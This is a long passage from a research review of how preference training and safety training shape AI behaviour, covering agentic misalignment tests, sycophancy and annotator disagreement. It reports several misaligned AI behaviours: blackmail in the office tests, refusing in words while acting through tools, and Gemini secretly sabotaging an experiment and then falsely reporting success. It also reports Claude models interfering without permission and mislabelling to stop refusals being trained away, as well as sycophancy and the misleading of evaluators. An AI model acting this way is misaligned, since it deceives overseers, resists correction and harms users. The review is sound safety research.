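To get better transcripts, the researchers added instructions when sampling the replies and removed them before training. The most effective instructions were to admit uncertainty, act openly and stay within established rules. The assistant declined the harmful option with or without these instructions, but with them it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. A partial repeat with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset gave similar results, so differences in the number of transcripts do not explain the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. However, the instructions may also have changed other things, such as how cautious the replies were, so the effect of the reasons alone is uncertain.

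In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma, not the AI. For example, the security architect of a power grid asks how much an automated defence system should do without human approval. The assistant discusses the trade-offs and leaves the decision to the people responsible. It calls no tools and faces no threat. Claude wrote the replies and then rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The rewriting proved the most important step.

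Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on the advice data also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies risks teaching a model only to pass one test. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

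Claude 4's original safety training did not carry over from chat to tool use, but the advice data, which was also chat, did, so the chat format was not the whole problem. Anthropic's simple harmlessness environments mostly contained harmful requests or attempts to trick the model into helping with them. A model can do well on those by learning to refuse bad requests, but that rule gives it no guidance when nobody has made one. The advice data covers dilemmas in which a goal conflicts with the rules, and the office tests contain the same conflict. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot failed because of the same kind of ambiguity, since two different rules fitted nearly all of its training data.

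#### Unused tools and new documents

In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) to some of the chat environments. The tools were never useful for the task, and the user's message stayed the same. Misalignment on the three tests fell faster, an effect they describe as small but significant. Because the system prompts changed too, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the tools.

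Training models on synthetic documents about the constitution, along with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

### How much these results say about RLHF

Most of the detailed figures come from SFT, which let the researchers test many datasets quickly. They report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards. The results help show what safety data should contain, but they do not isolate the effect of the preference stage. To isolate it, a developer could start from one SFT model, run the same RLHF procedure once with chat tasks and once with chat and agentic tasks, and compare all three models. Anthropic also studied its own models with its own tests, so checks on other models are valuable.

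*SIGMA* (2026) trained models only on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas, yet safety improved in tests where the models acted over many steps. Both SFT and reinforcement learning produced this improvement. The reinforcement learning version combined a scoring rubric with a reward based on a written specification of good behaviour, and the rubric alone had no effect on agentic misalignment. A balanced specification that explained its rules worked best.

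Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They trained it on five-rule constitutions, using synthetic documents, SFT and reinforcement learning with an AI judge. One constitution gave no reasons for its rules, one only stated that they were binding, and one justified most of them by America's interests. The models learned the constitutions' preferences, but none improved on the agentic misalignment test, and two misbehaved somewhat more often than the original model. The type of reason also made little difference in other tests. The two results are compatible, because the model is small and America's interests are a much narrower justification than the ethical reasoning in Anthropic's advice data, but adding reasons to rules does not guarantee better behaviour in agents.

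Later rewards can also work against earlier training. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests and the constitution-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. Anthropic's finding that good behaviour survived reinforcement learning therefore applies to rewards that favour good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

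### Refusing in words but acting anyway

The office tests change several things from ordinary chat at once, giving the model tools, a new name, a strong goal and a reason to resist its employer. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) changed less. It gave six models harmful requests with tools available, and sometimes a model refused a request in its text while carrying it out with a tool call. This happened in 219 cases even when the system prompt stressed safety.

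In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each harmful request, one for plain chat and one for a model with suitable tools, such as a tool for changing a student's grade. The requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions. The last column of the table covers only the requests that the model had refused in chat.

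| Open model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The two models that refused most often in chat, Llama and Qwen, had very different rates of unsafe tool calls, so a chat refusal rate is a poor guide to an agent's safety. A low rate in the last column can also mislead. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

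Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern in the models' internal activity that separates harmful from harmless chat requests. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then made no call. The weakening of this pattern seems to explain only part of the failure.

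Some of the gap may have other causes. The tool-use requests named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. A model that refuses a request only some of the time would also show a gap between two attempts in plain chat. The study did not compare the models with versions that lacked preference training, so it cannot show whether RLHF caused the gap or failed to prevent it.

### Preference training on agents' own actions

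If annotators never judged tool use, a natural remedy is to collect preferences about it. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, did this with DPO on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly, so refusing outright would often be wrong. For example, one user asks for help freeing as much disk space as possible, and the agent should work out that it must keep important files.

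All 19 open models that Plaut examined scored poorly on safety, although their developers had already given at least four of them safety training. The models tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut then trained those four on preference pairs of complete task attempts, which AI evaluators had scored for safety and helpfulness. Safety improved greatly on tasks absent from the training data, according to an evaluator that had not supplied the training labels.

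After a second round of DPO, this time for helpfulness, Plaut's models kept 84% of the safety advantage that models trained only for safety had over models trained only for helpfulness. But safer models were consistently less helpful, even when Plaut trained for both qualities together and the data included attempts that scored well on both. The study suggests that preference training can make agents safer when the pairs contain agents' actions, though the labels came from AI evaluators, and the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark.

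SFT on agentic data can have a similar side effect. *AgentAlign* (2025) reported safety improvements of 35.8% to 79.5% in three model families, with little loss of usefulness. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) applied the method to a small Qwen model and used harder tests of ordinary tool use. The model's score on multi-step tool calling fell from 64% to 17% because it had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. Such a model would score well on a safety test that counts only harmful actions.

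### Newer models and less familiar tests

The original office scenarios have become less useful as tests. Anthropic reported a rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a small replication in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), none of four recent models from three developers committed blackmail or espionage under ordinary prompting. The paper attributes this to the scenarios having been public long enough for developers' training to cover them, and calls for harder, less public ones.

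Some of the improvement may also depend on models recognising a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below the rates of 2025. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's 0% blackmail rate may therefore partly have the same cause.

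Lynch and colleagues also searched for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one, a company planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the agent running the experiment had objected on the model's behalf. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, in one case by replacing a file so that the experiment did nothing and then reporting success. None of the Claude models interfered secretly, but Opus 4.6 interfered openly and without permission in 13 runs, and Opus 4.8 in five. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to both Opus models.

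In another experiment, AI judges assessed whether a model had followed its operator's instructions. The model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that the correct one would be used to train such refusals away, compared with 3.3% when told that the opposite label would be penalised.

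In these two cases the Claude models overstepped their authority for ethical reasons, whereas in the blackmail tests models had set ethics aside to reach a goal. Training that emphasises ethical reasoning might encourage such overstepping, but Lynch and colleagues did not compare models with and without it. They also found the scenarios by searching for failures in particular models, so the rates cannot be used to rank models. The cases show that success on the original tests did not carry over to every conflict an agent may face.

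Real agents caused harm in 2026 too, including OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that badly specified rewards may have been one factor. But we can't tell from such incidents how much chat-based RLHF contributed, because there is no matched model without preference training to compare against.

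## Raters who reward agreement, length and confidence

Preference training can also go wrong in ordinary chat, if raters consistently like something the developer does not want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, because the new version was sycophantic. Sycophancy means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false claim.

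OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail about the training.

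After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

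OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment" and did not report training the same model with and without the thumbs data. Several things changed together, so we can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reaction. Users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, which is the circularity that Casper and colleagues warned about. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews and block launches over such problems even when user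 trials look good.

### Agreeable answers against correct ones

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had measured the same tendency under controlled conditions two years earlier, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

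All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, but so had nearly every assistant of the time, so their shared training does not show that the feedback was responsible. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the annotators' choices when the others were equal. No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although annotators also favoured truthful replies.

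The team then tested agreement against truth with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for comment. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects a preference for explanation over blunt denial.

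Crowdworkers without internet access compared the agreeable replies with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers deliberately made the test severe by using the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts as each agreeable reply. But the test was lenient in that the crowdworkers had not stated the misconception themselves, whereas a ChatGPT user who clicks a thumbs button is often judging a reply to their own claim.

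### Length and confidence

People also tend to approve of answers that are long or sound confident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people accepted flawed answers that were assertive or wordy. It also describes a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, who fitted a reward model to upvotes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange and used it to train a language model. The language model then wrote longer replies of lower quality.

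If thorough answers tend to be long, a reward model can learn to favor length even when voters are unbiased and every upvote was deserved. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot similarly learned a wrong rule from correct labels. Biased votes would make the problem worse, and a developer who looked only at the trained model could not tell whether it favored length because of biased votes or because thorough answers tend to be long.

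### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's answers. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For reading, they tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they automatically rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people relied on a few simple tests.

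The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns of the table show how often they accepted a wrong answer to questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Errors before RLHF | Errors after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
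|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they did not try less hard. On reading, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On programming, they wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

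#### The missing stories

A later check of the code casts doubt on how far this finding applies to normal RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reading model had received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right.

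Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved. In their repeat of the original setup, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose, but here it did not. The full passages explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the reasoning may explain why accuracy did not fall.

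They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, since people with little time cannot check a long passage either. That is a reasonable model of some annotation work, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice. The human results still show that a model can badly mislead evaluators when its rewards are assigned without enough information to check its answers. It is unclear how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs.

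### What newer preference data rewards

The models in these studies are now several generations old. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a newer study for Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with users in three datasets of human choices: HH-RLHF, from 2022, one from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment. Community Alignment is the newest, has annotators from five countries and aims to capture diverse values. An AI grader rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement, and separately judged whether the user's claim was valid. The grader's verdicts matched people's on about 92% of test items.

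| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Raters have a modest preference for agreement, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, such as when a user states a true fact. Sharma and colleagues had not separated those cases. Important exceptions include users' invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, where the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the annotators' role may explain some of this variation, because a Chatbot Arena voter picks a personal favourite and a Community Alignment annotator may be thinking more about values.

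They also tested 14 models on prompts designed to invite undeserved agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different user also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. These results give some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory and show that sycophancy in a finished assistant does not come only from human labels.

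### How training magnifies a small bias

A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the policy. Suppose two replies are equally good and the starting model gives them equally often, but the reward model scores the more agreeable one 0.5 higher. Annotators would need to prefer it only 62% of the time to produce that gap. The exact solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by

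exp(0.5 / β)

With β = 0.1, this is exp(5), or about 148, so the agreeable reply goes from half of the output to 99.3%. If it had started at 1%, it would reach 60%. With β = 0.5, as in the earlier length example, the reply would go from half to only 73%.

Among HH-RLHF pairs where one reply was more agreeable, annotators preferred that reply 59% of the time. By the same calculation, if agreeableness alone explained this preference, the reward gap would be about 0.35, and training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable reply by about 35. For Community Alignment, the multiplier would be about 2.7. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because agreeable replies may also have been better in other ways and much of the agreement was deserved.

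Training also magnifies good preferences. If the agreeable reply is false and annotators mark it down by 1 point for that, the 0.5 bias towards agreement still leaves the correct reply ahead by 0.5, and training multiplies its odds by 148. The bias decides the outcome only when annotators see a quality difference of less than 0.5, which is most likely when they can't check the answer, as with Wen's time-limited evaluators and Sharma's hardest misconceptions.

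It may also help explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimised against Claude 2's preference model. During reinforcement learning, the assistant's feedback on users' arguments became more sycophantic, and it more often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. Best-of-n sampling from a different model, with up to 32 replies, reduced these repeated mistakes and made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. Best-of-32 can raise a reply's probability by a factor of at most 32, so it also searches far less aggressively than the formula allows. The assistant was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which suggests that earlier training contributed.

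Changing the weights of several rewards can have a similarly abrupt effect. Suppose a developer's main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs ratings score the flattering one 1.5 points higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the honest reply leads by 0.25 points, but with equal weights the flattering one leads by the same amount. At β = 0.1, and with equal starting probabilities, this change cuts the share of honest replies from 92% to 8%. OpenAI has not published its weights, but a seemingly harmless change could have made GPT-4o more flattering in this way.

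### Four possible remedies

#### Controlling for length

A developer can add a term for length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(q(A) − q(B) + γ × (length of A − length of B))

After fitting, the developer scores replies by q, without the length term. In the kettle example, annotators gave reply C a point for its three extra paragraphs. If γ accounts for that point, C drops from 0.5 above reply A to 0.5 below it, which is the correct order.

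Some longer replies deserve their higher ratings. A reply might be longer because it includes a useful warning, and correcting for length would remove the credit for that warning. To separate the effect of length from that of content, a developer needs pairs of replies that differ in length but not in content. Even then, controlling for length may not be enough, since it did not stop over-optimisation in DPO-style training.

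#### Better-qualified raters

Experts should catch more errors, but none of these studies compared them directly with ordinary raters. Wen's evaluators were experienced at the tasks and still accepted many wrong answers. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who had the whole passage and no time limit, so access and time may matter as much as expertise. That kind of checking is too expensive for most training data. A developer also has to act on what experts report, which OpenAI did not do with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

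Sharma and colleagues also suggest using more raters per pair, but this helps with individual mistakes and not with a shared bias.

#### Help from AI

An AI system could help a person judge an answer by writing test cases, criticising the answer or arguing against it. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such help had not tested it on errors that look convincing. They tried a detector based on a model's internal activity instead. It spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them, but it did barely better than chance on the models from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF experiment.

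Replacing human raters with an AI judge can still produce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO on an AI judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they downplayed them. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

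In Sharma's experiments, the Claude 2 preference model selected less sycophantic replies when the team began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Without that exchange, on the hardest misconceptions, the preference model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time when selecting from 4,096 replies by a model told to be sycophantic. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time.

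#### Correcting what the model inferred

A choice between two replies doesn't reveal the reason for it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct the reasons a preference model infers. A language model first lists possible reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and groups them into 10 or 15 named qualities, such as "emotional depth" for films. The preference model then learns how much a person values each quality. After each choice, the person sees up to three of these inferences in plain words and can remove or change them.

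In two experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Restricting the model to the named qualities made it 8.1 percentage points more accurate on new dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on new films than restricting it to the same number of random directions. Letting people keep or remove inferences added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but had no measurable effect for films. Letting them choose from five levels of liking added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

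In every condition, people preferred the profiles that included their edits, even when the edits had not made the film predictions more accurate. Approval is therefore a poor test of whether a profile is right, as it can be for a chatbot's reply. The method might still help with a bias that people would reject once they saw it written down, such as a preference for long answers. It may be harder to apply to chatbots. The 15 qualities the researchers listed for language-model replies, including conciseness and emotional resonance, captured only 6% of the variation between replies, compared with 15% for films and dilemmas. The researchers did not test edits to these qualities with people.

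### Whether the labels record real preferences

Some apparent biases may be what people want. A user who asks for comfort may prefer a warm reply for good reasons, and a long answer may be more useful to a beginner. Removing every preference for agreement or length may make the model worse for these users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make this point about agreement, and their grader counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for a correction.

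Ghafouri and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that many labels express no stable preference. They looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of such pairs in PRISM, and in 36% in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was. One annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

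Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM. They judged that 57% came from people with no real view of the content and another 32% from people who formed their views on the spot. These percentages describe only ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they do not show that most preference labels reflect no real view. The PluriHarms comparison used only seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers also acknowledge that no one has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

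The two arguments can apply to different labels in the same dataset. Asking some annotators the same question twice, in different words, would help a developer find unstable labels, but an annotator who always picks the longer or more flattering reply would pass that test. For factual questions, the developer can include pairs where the right answer is known and see whether annotators still choose it when the wrong one is longer, more confident or closer to what the user believes. For questions of tone or taste, there may be no right answer, and the developer has to decide which preferences the model should follow.

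## Annotators who disagree about what is safe or good

A developer whose raters disagree can hire experts and hope that their training leads them to the same answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether experts agree about AI replies on mental health, where a bad reply can be fatal. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies to invented messages on subjects from suicidal thoughts to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the replies. The psychiatrists practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then worked alone without knowing which model wrote each reply. They scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of any harm it might cause.

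### How far the psychiatrists agreed

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies rather than from differences between raters or error. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities and was 0.27 overall, all below the 0.40 commonly treated as the upper limit of "poor" agreement. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall figure to about 0.53, which is "fair". By the standard formula, reaching 0.75 ("excellent") would take nine similar raters overall and 32 for the quality with the least agreement. An average over that many people would be stable, but it might not match any individual's view.

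The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explains the AI's limits and when to seek professional help. One of them, Rater C, gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 96% of those that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A's first concern was whether a reply could hurt someone, B's was whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and C's was whether it suited people from different cultures.

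Raters disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Scores differed from the three raters' average by about 0.60 points for replies about hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The gap between these subjects is statistically significant but modest on a five-point scale.

These results probably overstate how often the psychiatrists would disagree when choosing between two replies. A rater who is one point stricter about everything lowers the intraclass correlation but still picks the same reply from each pair. Most replies also scored well on harm, which left few real differences for the raters to agree on. The two would probably still rank some pairs differently, because they differed in more than strictness. B's scores for empathy and boundaries were closely correlated (0.90), while A's were only loosely correlated (0.40).

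Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects three coherent clinical outlooks. The interviews support this for boundaries, but the harm scores are harder to interpret. They describe C as seeing the most potential harm because C gave the highest harm scores, but a 5 on the published scale means no foreseeable harm. Unless C read the scale backwards, C considered the replies safer than the other two raters did, while giving them low marks for empathy and boundaries. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency in each person's ratings.

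The disagreement among three psychiatrists trained in the United States shows that expertise does not guarantee agreement, but three people are too few to estimate how often experts disagree. Agreement also depended on which model wrote the replies. On boundaries, the average deviation was 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.65 for Llama 3.2. A developer who finds good agreement on one model's replies should therefore check again when the model changes.

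### Larger and more varied groups

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per conversation for *DICES Dataset*. In one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers aimed for equal numbers from four ethnic groups and three age groups, and kept 104 raters after a quality check.

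Most annotation projects use only three to five raters per item, which is too few to reveal a split in opinion. Suppose 40% of people consider a conversation unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe 35% of the time, and a majority of five will do so 32% of the time. The label then depends heavily on who rated the conversation, and a dataset that keeps only the majority label does not show the split.

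Jafari and colleagues report that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement in the DICES data. Which group agrees most among its own members depends on how agreement is measured. Latine raters scored highest on a standard measure of reliability, but White raters scored highest when Aroyo and colleagues counted the share who chose the most popular answer.

The quality check removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This kind of filter for careless raters can also remove people who consistently apply a strict standard. A similar check on the psychiatrists' boundaries scores might have flagged Rater C, whose reason for giving so many 2s came out only in an interview.

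*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) broadened the range of raters to 1,500 people, who scored replies in 8,011 conversations, with an emphasis on value-laden and culturally controversial topics. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the same data to study personalisation, reports that they came from 75 countries. Participants described in their own words how an AI should behave, and each score is linked to a pseudonymous profile, so researchers can check whose preferences a model has learned. The British and American samples match the census for age, gender and ethnicity. But everyone was an English-speaking online worker, so the participants from other countries may differ a good deal from their compatriots. Some of the variation in scores is also instability, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that participants often scored nearly identical exchanges quite differently.

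### What a test on new workers can show

OpenAI's 2022 test of InstructGPT was more reassuring. Its reward models were only about 3 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of labellers left out of training than those of labellers included in it. But both groups came from the same pool, so the test could not detect a preference that the whole pool shared and another population would reject.

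In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show how badly a reward model can serve people who provide little of its training data. They had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different preferences and trained one reward model on the combined choices. They then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on that reward. The last two columns show how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original's.

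| Larger group : smaller group | Reward accuracy, larger group | Reward accuracy, smaller group | Wins, larger group | Wins, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to make the reward model worse than guessing for the smaller group, and training then made the language model worse for that group than before. At ten to one, a test on new annotators drawn in the same proportions would show about 69% accuracy overall, so a developer who repeated OpenAI's check would see nothing wrong. Real groups overlap more than these simulated ones, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

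### What pooled comparisons leave out

Suppose 70% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from reply A compared with reply B, and the other 30% lose 10. If everyone chooses the reply that is better for them, A wins 70% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But the average effect of giving A instead of B is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3

The reward model therefore prefers A, the reply that does more harm than good. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, training makes the policy give A more than 99.9% of the time.

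If the minority lost only 0.1, the average effect would be +0.67, but the comparisons would be the same, so no method could distinguish the two cases from the comparisons alone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always rank options by their average benefit when something hidden affects people's choices.

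Random errors reveal a little about how strongly people feel, because people make more mistakes when the stakes are small. If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, those who gain 1 pick A only 73% of the time, and those who lose 10 almost never do. A still wins 51% of comparisons. Raising the minority's loss from 10 to 100 would make almost no difference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for students who need the money.

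#### The voting rule behind the reward model

The same paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by a voting rule called Borda count. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of replies compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

When a Bradley-Terry model fits such data as well as possible, each reply's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite. A higher-scoring reply also has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent. Ranking replies by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

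Under Borda count, adding a third reply can reverse the order of the other two. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of direct comparisons, but A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 70% because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model therefore scores B highest, but it would score A highest if the developer removed C from the data. The replies in a preference dataset usually come from the starting model, so sampling from a different model can change the learned order even if nobody's preferences change. Borda count can also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

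Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling annotators' preferences correctly ranks replies by average benefit if hidden differences between people add the same kind of random variation to every reply. They also point out that giving extra weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if a small group has extreme ones.

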